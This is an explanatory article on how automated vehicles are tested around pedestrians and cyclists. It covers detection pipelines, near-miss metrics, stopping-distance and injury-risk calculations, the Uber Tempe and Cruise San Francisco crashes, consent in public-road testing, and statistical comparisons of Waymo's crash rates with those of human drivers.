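# Testing automated vehicles around pedestrians and cyclists: road trials, test tracks and simulation

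## What does testing an automated vehicle around pedestrians and cyclists involve?

An automated vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle whose sensors and software do all the driving within set conditions, such as one mapped part of a city, without a human driver having to take over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China already run taxis of this kind. These taxis share the streets with vulnerable road users, the researchers' term for people with no vehicle body around them, mainly pedestrians and cyclists. Testing an AV around them means finding out whether it detects a person early enough and responds well. Testers cannot send people into the vehicle's path, so much of the field relies on substitutes: soft dummies, recordings, simulators and laboratory rigs.

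### From detection to braking

An AV responds to a person on the road in a series of steps, which it repeats many times a second. Some newer systems merge several steps into one neural network, but the tasks stay the same, and each can fail differently.

1. Detection: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) register that something is there. A child behind a parked van may give them nothing to register.
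2. Classification: the software assigns the object to a type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. A person pushing a bicycle fits two types, and the software of an Uber test car kept switching types before the car killed a woman doing exactly that in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.
3. Tracking: the software links one moment's detections to the next, which yields a speed and a direction. If a pedestrian passes behind a lamp post, the software may take the figure that emerges for someone new, with no history and therefore no known speed.
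4. Prediction: the software estimates where the person will be over the next few seconds. If it simply extends present motion, someone waiting at the kerb will wait there forever.
5. Planning: the software chooses a path and a speed. A planner that holds out for certainty about the person's intentions can use up the distance it needed for stopping.
6. Action: the brakes and steering carry out the plan. On a wet road the tyres may grip less than the plan assumed.

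Late detection can cause a collision even if everything after it works. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users*, simulated a car with a sensor range of 20 m travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian crossing at 1.8 m/s. The pedestrian came into view 3.3 seconds into the run, and the car braked but hit the pedestrian at 5.0 seconds. In a second run with the same planner, a roadside transmitter broadcast the pedestrian's position. The car began to slow at 2.1 seconds, and the pedestrian got across.

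The planner had a gentler response, which was to slow slightly and early for people more than two seconds' travel away. At 15 m/s that is 30 m, so a 20 m sensor could never trigger it. The simulated broadcast had no delay and lost no messages, so the result is better evidence for the value of an extra second than for roadside radio. A robotaxi's sensors typically have a range of more than 20 m on an open road, but a row of parked vans can cut any sensor's useful view to that or less.

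### Why people are harder to handle than cars

Pedestrians are small enough for a parked car or a hedge to hide completely, and they can stop, turn back or start running within a step. Cyclists move faster and can swing out around an opening car door. Lane markings help to predict a car's path, but they are little help in predicting a pedestrian's, or a cyclist's where there is no cycle lane. According to WHO's *Safer walking and cycling crucial for road safety and better health* (2025), only 0.2 percent of the world's roads have cycle lanes.

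People also behave differently from one another, and the same person may behave differently from day to day. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) contrast encounters between vehicles, which mostly follow traffic rules and move in fairly constrained ways, with pedestrian behaviour, which depends on context, psychology, surroundings and physical ability. Someone who walks slowly needs a longer gap in traffic and may misjudge whether a gap is long enough.

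The other road user's direction of travel also matters. In the simulations by He and colleagues, the same short-sighted car coped well with an e-scooter ahead of it in its own lane. The scooter was travelling at 13.4 m/s, so the car gained on it at only 1.6 m/s and had plenty of time. The crossing pedestrian was far slower and had almost no speed in the car's direction, so the car closed the gap at nearly its full 15 m/s.

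Pedestrians and cyclists also have no protective shell, so in a collision their bodies have to absorb part of the energy. According to the European Commission's road-safety guidance, the human body tolerates only a limited force before the injury becomes severe or fatal.

The toll is large. The World Health Organization counted 1.16 million road deaths in 2025, more than half of them people walking, cycling or riding motorcycles, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). For pedestrians and cyclists alone, PAHO's *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* gives worldwide figures for 2021: 274,000 pedestrians and 71,000 cyclists, or 29 percent of all road deaths between them. (PAHO is WHO's regional office for the Americas.)

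The US road-safety agency NHTSA estimates that 6,529 pedestrians and 1,148 cyclists died in 2025, about a fifth of all US traffic deaths. Pedestrian deaths fell 8 percent from 2024 and cyclist deaths rose 4 percent (*Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*, 2026). The European Union's final count for 2025 is 19,350 road deaths (European Commission, *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths*, 2026). In 2024, pedestrians made up 18 percent of the EU's road deaths and cyclists 9 percent, according to data the Commission published with its preliminary count for 2025 (*EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*).

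Nearly all of these people died in crashes with human drivers, so the counts measure the existing danger and not the performance of AVs. Testers can still use them to choose which conditions to test. In 2024, 76 percent of US pedestrian deaths happened in the dark and 73 percent away from intersections, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026). An estimated 27 percent of the pedestrians killed had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 g/dL, the usual US limit for driving. A test programme limited to sober adults using zebra crossings in daylight would not cover the conditions in which most of these deaths happen.

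### How testers measure an encounter

Collisions are too rare and too crude a measure to use alone, so testers also record how close an encounter came to a collision. Several of these measures are lengths of time.

Time to arrival (TTA) is the number of seconds until the vehicle reaches the crossing point if it keeps its speed. Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their speed and course. TTC is undefined if they are not on a collision course. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the number of seconds between one road user leaving the conflict point, where their paths cross, and the other reaching it. A tester can compute TTA and TTC at any moment because they are projections, but can measure PET only once both road users have passed.

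Suppose a woman steps out to cross when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 42 m from the crossing point. The TTA is 3.0 seconds. Her decision is an example of gap acceptance, which is a pedestrian's or cyclist's decision to cross in front of an approaching vehicle, given the time available. If she clears the car's path after 2.2 seconds and the car never slows, the PET is 0.8 seconds. TTC would not register the risk because the two were not on a collision course, but a stumble would have put her in front of the car. Wang and colleagues treat a PET below 1.5 seconds as critical. A small PET needs some interpretation, however, because a pedestrian who waits for a car to pass and then walks out close behind it also produces one, at little risk.

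If the vehicle does hit someone, the main measure is impact speed, its speed at the moment of contact. This depends on stopping distance, which has two parts: the ground the vehicle covers before the brakes bite and the ground it covers while braking. For a vehicle at speed v, with a delay t and a constant deceleration a,

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Take a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

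| Speed | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) | 8.3 m | 5.0 m | 13.3 m |
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 13.9 m | 13.8 m | 27.7 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the total stopping distance roughly doubles when the speed rises by two thirds, from 30 to 50 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car at 30 km/h stops with more than 6 m to spare. The car at 50 km/h has 6.1 m left when its brakes begin to work and hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. Halving the delay to 0.5 seconds lowers the impact speed to about 11 km/h, which is why testers care about tenths of a second in detection.

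### What impact speed does to a person

*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), a meta-analysis of 20 studies, estimates a struck pedestrian's risk of death at 5 percent at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10 percent at 37 km/h, 50 percent at 59 km/h and 90 percent at 80 km/h. Each additional 1 km/h raises the odds of death by about 11 percent. The analysis also found signs of publication bias, so the exact speeds are somewhat uncertain.

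Newer American data give a lower risk of death at moderate speeds. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes and found a 10 percent risk of death at 50 km/h and a 50 percent risk at 68 km/h. Because crash databases contain too many severe cases, the researchers reweighted theirs to match national figures. Their sample is small, though, and leaves out everyone under 16.

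Death is not the only harm that counts. Monfort and Mueller found that the risk of serious or fatal injury reaches 10 percent at only 24 km/h. For cyclists, the airbag maker Autoliv puts the speed for a 10 percent risk of serious injury at 20 to 25 km/h. With the American study's averages for age, sex and height of the vehicle's front end, its formula for serious or fatal injury at an impact speed v in km/h reduces to

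p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091·(v − 42.8)))

The value of p is about 28 percent at the 37 km/h of the example above and under 4 percent at 11 km/h. The extra half second of delay therefore raises the risk about eightfold, and a test that recorded only "hit" for both runs would not show that difference.

The risk of serious or fatal injury also depends on the height of the vehicle's front end. At 56 km/h, the risk was 52 percent at the median car's front-end height and 91 percent at the median pickup truck's. At 24 km/h, there was hardly any difference.

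### Emergency braking tests and AV tests

Many human-driven cars can already brake for pedestrians using automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes only when a collision is imminent. Euro NCAP, the European programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars, tests AEB in set scenarios, such as an adult walking out from the near side of the road or the car coming up behind a cyclist. In this field, a scenario is a described traffic situation with parameters such as speeds, distances and timing, which testers can run repeatedly. The car approaches at a fixed speed, a soft dummy follows a fixed path, and the testers record whether the car stops or how much speed it loses.

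An AV can run through the same scenarios, and He and colleagues built their simulator around Euro NCAP's. But a good result means less for an AV. An AEB test begins when the situation is already dangerous and checks whether a backup works. An AV has to handle everything before that point, including slowing beside a row of parked vans, giving way at a crossing and leaving a cyclist enough room. If it often needs an emergency stop, something earlier has probably gone wrong. It also has no attentive driver to step in if the braking fails.

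AV tests also have to catch unnecessary braking. A vehicle that brakes for every person on the pavement would do well in tests with dummies, but it would be useless in a city and would risk being hit from behind. Wang and colleagues therefore count abrupt braking, above 2.5 m/s², as well as collisions. Unlike an AEB dummy, a real pedestrian may also react to the AV, either hesitating or walking because it slowed.

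### Where testing happens

Testers can use five kinds of venue, and two distinctions help in comparing them. In open-loop testing, the system receives recorded data and testers score its output, which cannot affect what comes next. In closed-loop testing, the system's actions change what follows, as they do in traffic. An in-the-loop test connects a real component to a simulated world that reacts to it. The component may be the driving software, a piece of hardware such as the on-board computer, a whole vehicle or a person.

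| Venue | What testers control | What it costs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public road | Route, hours and safety driver (a person on board who takes over when the automation errs) | Vehicles, staff, long periods of driving, and risk to bystanders | Dangerous encounters on demand; exact repeats |
| Test track | Speeds, positions, timing and, at some sites, light and rain | A closed site, dummies, a crew, and time to reset every run | Crowds and clutter; people who react |
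| Recorded data | Which scenes the system receives | Collecting and labelling the data; replays are cheap | Any effect of the vehicle's actions on the scene |
| Simulation | Everything, including weather and the behaviour of people | Building and checking the models; further runs are cheap | Whatever the models lack |
| Mixed rigs | The simulated part of the encounter | Special equipment and, with human participants, their time | Physical danger, and with it perhaps some natural caution |

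The same scenario can play out very differently in simulation, on a test track and on a public road. Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian standing 2 m from the kerb at a zebra crossing while an AV approaches at 30 km/h, with a TTA of 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds. They ran the scenario 20 times at each TTA with each of their pedestrian models. A track crew could stage the same approach with a dummy, but someone would have to decide beforehand when the dummy starts to move. On a public road, the crew would have to wait for a pedestrian to arrive at the right moment, and that person would not have agreed to take part.

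## Why is it dangerous to run these tests on public roads?

A road test puts an unfinished driving system among people who have no part in the test. Developers expect the system to make mistakes and usually rely on a safety driver to catch them. That arrangement failed in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States. The car was a Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. At 9:58 p.m. it was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. The woman, 49, was pushing her bicycle across the road from left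 to right at a place with no crosswalk.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 m) away, but the software then misinterpreted the sensor data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
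| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency |
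| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the car sounds an alert |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's tracking history. Without earlier positions, it could not calculate a direction or speed, so it treated the woman as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted her path from how that type of object usually moves, and vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane. As a result, until 1.5 seconds before the impact, it never predicted that she would be in the car's lane.

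The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It did not treat crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from the person's movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people cross away from crosswalks, since it trained its safety drivers to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

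The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but the car did not brake hard. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second delay during which the software checked the hazard and the safety driver could take over. The car did not warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car had lost some speed, mainly because it was approaching a right turn, and hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

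Besides the delay, Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 m from the woman when the emergency began. Even without the delay, braking within those limits would have left the car hitting her at roughly 50 km/h. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the limit on build-up fourfold, and let the car brake even when that could only make a collision less severe. With the higher limit, the same calculation gives an impact speed of roughly 35 km/h.

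The Volvo had also come from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. This switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so the results probably overstate the Volvo system's performance somewhat.

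That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. In-car video shows her looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against inattention, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

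### What a safety driver can and cannot do

A safety driver can take control at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating, and can recognise a person the software mistakes for something else. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver at Tempe would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, enough time to prevent the crash.

A safety driver cannot see what the software is about to do. When Uber's software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the woman and needed about 21 m to stop, even with the hardest braking the road surface allowed. A driver who waited to see whether the car would react, and then took half a second to press the pedal, could not have stopped in time. To be of use, safety drivers have to step in before they know whether the car will brake by itself.

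Safety drivers also have to stay alert for hours when nothing goes wrong, which people are bad at. Psychologists call this decline in watchfulness automation complacency. Research reviewed by the NTSB found it in simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, and in investigations of aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People miss more failures when failures are rare, so a safety driver's attention is likely to decline as the automation improves. The Tempe driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. On the earlier lap that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

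Uber caught 18 other safety drivers breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The true number was probably higher, because the company rarely checked the video from inside its cars, and usually only after someone had reported a problem.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one. A tablet had made it easier to log the car's errors, so the company gave that job to the driver. This removed a second person to watch the road, who might also have objected to the driver using a phone. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept its cars to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

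### What supervised miles hide

Waymo has estimated how many collisions its safety drivers prevented. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, analysed 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with safety drivers, plus 65,000 miles without them. They used counterfactual simulation, which means replaying a real event in a simulator with one thing changed, in this case that the safety driver did not take over.

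For each takeover, the team fed the recorded sensor data to the software version that had been in the car and let it drive on in simulation for a few seconds. Sometimes the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user. The team did not automatically count this as a collision, because the other person might have reacted to the change in the car's behaviour. For example, the software might have slowed for a pedestrian on the pavement when the safety driver saw no need to. In a plain replay, the car behind would hit the slowing Waymo, but a real driver would probably have braked. The team therefore used models of human reactions to estimate what the other road user would have done.

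In more than 99.9 percent of takeovers, the simulation produced no contact. The rest still accounted for most of the contacts in the study. Schwall and colleagues counted 47, ranging from a pedestrian walking into a stationary car to crashes that set off airbags. They list 18 as real and 29, or 62 percent, as simulated. The safety drivers avoided 27 of the simulated contacts, or 57 percent of all 47. In the other two, the car did hit or get hit, but less hard than in the simulation.

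This is good evidence that supervision protects people, at least when a company takes it seriously. Waymo chose drivers with good records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them continually for drowsiness. Supervision would probably protect people less in a programme run as loosely as Uber's.

A record of supervised driving can leave out many collisions that the cars would have had without their safety drivers. In the same data, counting only real contacts would have given 20 events instead of 47. Eight events were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, or would have been, and five of those eight reached that severity only in the simulation.

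The study provides little evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, because they were involved in only three contacts, one real and two simulated. Each time, the person bumped into the side of a stopped Waymo at low speed. Any single simulated outcome could also be wrong, because the simulated road users reacted in one fixed way, while a real person might have been looking elsewhere. The results are also out of date, since they describe software from 2019. By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles with no human driver.

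Counting how often safety drivers take over is a poor way around the problem, although California has required companies to report these takeovers every year. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that safety drivers sometimes step in needlessly and sometimes miss a danger that the car has also missed, which goes unrecorded if luck prevents a collision. The drivers' performance also changes as the automation improves, so a fall in takeovers may mean that the car is better or that the driver is less watchful. Critics cited by the NTSB add that a company can lower its count by letting the system drive for longer in doubtful situations, which makes the test more dangerous.

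### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Taking the safety driver out of the car ends the problem of inattention, but it also removes someone who might notice that the software has misunderstood the situation. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

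Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle up to the first collision, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The car then failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of its body had hit her, and was mistaken about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. As a result, it began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision because it clears the lane, but here it dragged the woman, who was caught under the car.

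This fault would have been hard to find in supervised testing. A safety driver who felt the car hit a person would almost certainly have stopped it and kept it still, so testers would rarely have seen what the software would do on its own in the seconds after a collision.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise paid a law firm to review its dealings with regulators. Commenting on that review, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that it quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors, which was also a client of the firm. Much of the public account of this crash therefore comes from investigations that the companies paid for,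 whereas an independent agency investigated the Tempe crash.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that two crashes, in Tempe and San Francisco, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes. They also mention a newer federal investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in 2026, causing minor injuries.

### Test subjects without consent

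Unlike robotaxi passengers and paid safety drivers, people who walk or cycle along a test route have not chosen to take part, and they may not even know that a test is going on. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology*, object that developing these systems on public roads forces other road users to take part and harms safety and public trust. They promote an alternative in which the real car and the real pedestrian move in separate areas and meet only in a shared virtual world, but their objection holds whether or not that alternative works.

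Defenders of road testing usually reply that human drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking them. In testimony to the US Senate about the Tempe investigation, the NTSB said that 36,560 people had died on American roads in 2018, mostly in crashes directly linked to human error, and that automation could reduce the toll significantly. If so, delaying automation would also lead to deaths, though nobody can identify the victims. Schwall and colleagues, all Waymo employees, also argue for learning on the road because a lesson from one car's mistake can permanently improve every car in the fleet, while average human driving hardly improves. Some evidence now supports this optimism. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymos had a crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas, but they warn that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a system "safe".

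The case for testing on public roads is strongest when the test car is no more dangerous than the car it replaces, and when developers can't learn the same thing elsewhere. Neither was true of Uber's crash in Tempe. An unmodified Volvo would probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a much lower speed. Uber could have used a dummy on a closed track to discover that its software did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

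The NTSB recommended safeguards for road testing rather than an end to it. It recommended that NHTSA require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and then evaluate each one. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had sent one in, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB also urged Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers before granting permission to test. These safeguards would reduce the risk to bystanders, but bystanders still would not have consented to it.

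### Why nobody may stage a near miss

An informative test would still be dangerous even if everyone involved had consented to it. A volunteer could step out in front of the car on a closed track, at the same distance and speed as in Tempe, while engineers recorded what happened. But the engineers would learn very little unless they were unsure whether the car would stop, and in that case they would be risking the volunteer's life.

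One successful stop would not prove much either. Suppose a car fails to stop in one in 1,000 such encounters. The engineers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and on average three volunteers would be hit. No responsible ethics committee would approve that, even with the volunteers' written consent, especially when a dummy could take their place.

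A safety driver does not remove this danger. If the driver takes over early enough to protect the volunteer, the test ends before anyone can see what the car would have done. If the driver waits, the volunteer's safety depends on the driver reacting in time, which did not happen in Tempe. Tests with real people therefore have to leave a wide margin of time or distance, which rules out the cases that would reveal most about the car's limits.

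Even the investigators of the Tempe crash faced these limits. Four nights after the crash, a police officer in dark clothing stood with a bicycle at several points along the woman's likely path, while a colleague drove the Uber car towards the scene at 5 mph (8 km/h). The driver could see her from 637 feet (194 m) away. The test helped to establish whether an attentive human could have seen the woman, but not how a car would respond at 45 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, used a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle to re-create the crash at its original speed with a standard Volvo XC90. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

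## Why do road miles say so little about harm to pedestrians and cyclists?

A company that cannot stage dangerous encounters can still drive its vehicles on ordinary routes and compare their crash count with that of human drivers. This comparison is difficult because drivers kill very few people per mile. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects from state records that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in the United States in 2025. Americans drove 3,311 billion miles that year, so there were 2.03 pedestrian deaths per billion miles, or one every 490 million miles. A car covering 12,000 miles a year would take about 41,000 years to drive that far.

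### How many death-free miles would be enough?

Suppose a fleet's pedestrian deaths occur at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without killing a pedestrian is e^(−rn). If r equals 3/n, that chance is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a pedestrian death, its true rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the rate.

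To show that a fleet kills fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, the bound has to fall below the human rate:

n = 3 / (2.03 per billion miles) ≈ 1.48 billion miles

Using NHTSA's lower estimate for 2025 of 6,529 pedestrian deaths, a fleet would need to drive 1.52 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. Cyclists die much less often, so the fleet would need about 8.7 billion miles without killing a cyclist, based on NHTSA's estimate of 1,148 cyclist deaths.

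Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this argument to automated driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The rate for all road deaths was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, and they calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires nearly 100 deaths. The same calculation for pedestrian deaths alone gives about 47 billion miles.

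Fleets are much larger than they were in 2016. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver, according to a company update, Waymo (2026). At that pace, they would take about seven years to cover 1.48 billion miles, but more than 40 to cover 8.7 billion.

Even then, a safe fleet could easily fail the test. A fleet that kills pedestrians at half the human rate would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 1.48 billion miles, and it has only a 22 percent chance of causing none. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the required distance rises to 2.3 billion miles.

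A single death can also be hard to interpret. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. He died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Comparisons of crash rates usually include such cases regardless of fault, because sorting human crashes by blame would be slow and contentious. One such death can therefore change the result even if no driver, human or automated, could have prevented it.

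The national rate is only a rough benchmark for robotaxis because it includes long stretches of rural road and motorway where hardly anyone walks. The human rate on the city streets where robotaxis work is probably higher. If it is twice as high, 740 million death-free miles would be enough. Waymo's total through June 2026 was 271.3 million. At the national rate, human drivers would kill about 0.55 pedestrians on average over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a 58 percent chance of killing none.

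### Two counts of Waymo's crashes

Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared after fewer miles. On its safety page, Waymo compares its injury crashes over those 271.3 million miles with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians where 93 were expected, a reduction of 93 percent, and 9 involving cyclists where 65 were expected, a reduction of 86 percent.

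Teoh and colleagues got less decisive results from about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove up to the end of 2024. They did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They found a 68 percent reduction across all kinds of crashes, but only one of the 64 crashes that figure is based on involved a pedestrian, and three involved cyclists.

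| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| What counts as a crash | Any crash with a reported injury | Any crash a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Pedestrian crashes, actual and expected | 7 and 93 | 1 and 4.2 |
| Cyclist crashes, actual and expected | 9 and 65 | 3 and 2.5 |
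| Human rate per million miles, pedestrians | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Human rate per million miles, cyclists | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Teoh and colleagues report a rate ratio, which is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human one. For pedestrians it is 0.24, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.69, so the data are consistent with a crash rate anywhere from 97 percent below the human rate to 69 percent above it. For cyclists the ratio is 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

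The second ratio is based on too few Waymo crashes to show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around cyclists. One crash fewer would have lowered it to about 0.8, and one more would have raised it to about 1.6. Even a fleet with half the human crash rate would have three or more cyclist crashes in 50 million miles about 13 percent of the time. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, so adding to the study's 222 billion miles of human driving data would not help.

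Waymo's larger sample gives much narrower ranges. If its expected numbers are right, the reduction is roughly 84 to 97 percent for pedestrians and 74 to 94 percent for cyclists, allowing only for chance.

But the results depend heavily on how many crashes human drivers would be expected to have. The two studies find similar crash rates for Waymo's cars, about 0.02 to 0.03 pedestrian crashes and 0.03 to 0.06 cyclist crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers, however, is four to five times as high in Waymo's comparison as in the IIHS study.

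This gap has several causes. Waymo raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. Teoh and colleagues compare Waymo with drivers across whole urban regions. Their San Francisco region includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, although Waymo was driving mainly in San Francisco itself. For injury crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27.

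Waymo's weighting makes sense because a car in a busy city centre meets more pedestrians than a car in a suburb, but the result might depend on it. At the human rates in the IIHS study, people driving 271.3 million miles would have about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes. Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes are still clearly fewer, with a ratio of 0.31 and an interval from about 0.12 to 0.63. Its 9 cyclist crashes give a ratio of 0.66, but the interval, from 0.30 to 1.25, includes 1, which would mean no difference.

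This check is biased against Waymo because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police, while the human rates include only crashes that the police recorded. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do is therefore strong. The evidence also suggests that they injure fewer cyclists, but it depends more on Waymo's method of estimating the human rate.

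### Do fewer injuries mean fewer deaths?

A fleet with 93 percent fewer pedestrian injuries may not have 93 percent fewer pedestrian deaths, because automated vehicles may have a different ratio of deaths to injuries from other traffic. In the United States in 2024, about one pedestrian was killed for every ten injured. NHTSA counted 7,080 deaths and estimates that 71,635 pedestrians were injured.

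Automated vehicles may not have the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers. The ratio has changed even for human drivers, with NHTSA's figures giving one death for every 14 injuries in 2016. An automated vehicle also fails in different ways from a person. It may prevent most low-speed bumps by sensing in every direction at once, yet hit someone at full speed because its software misinterprets sensor data, as the Uber car in Tempe did. On the other hand, a car that keeps to the speed limit and brakes early will tend to hit people at lower speeds, which should make deaths even rarer relative to injuries.

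Serious-injury crashes are a closer measure of harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58. This is encouraging, but the figure doesn't separate pedestrians and cyclists from car occupants, or deaths from injuries.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Instead, it cites simulations in which its software replaced a human driver in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. It plans to compare death rates once it has enough miles, and has published the human benchmarks in advance, which at least makes it harder to choose a flattering one later.

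### Crashes that nobody reports

Human drivers often don't report their crashes, sometimes to avoid a higher insurance premium. According to NHTSA research that both studies cite, 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. AV companies have to report every crash with an alleged injury and risk trouble with regulators if they don't. A direct comparison of reported crashes would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

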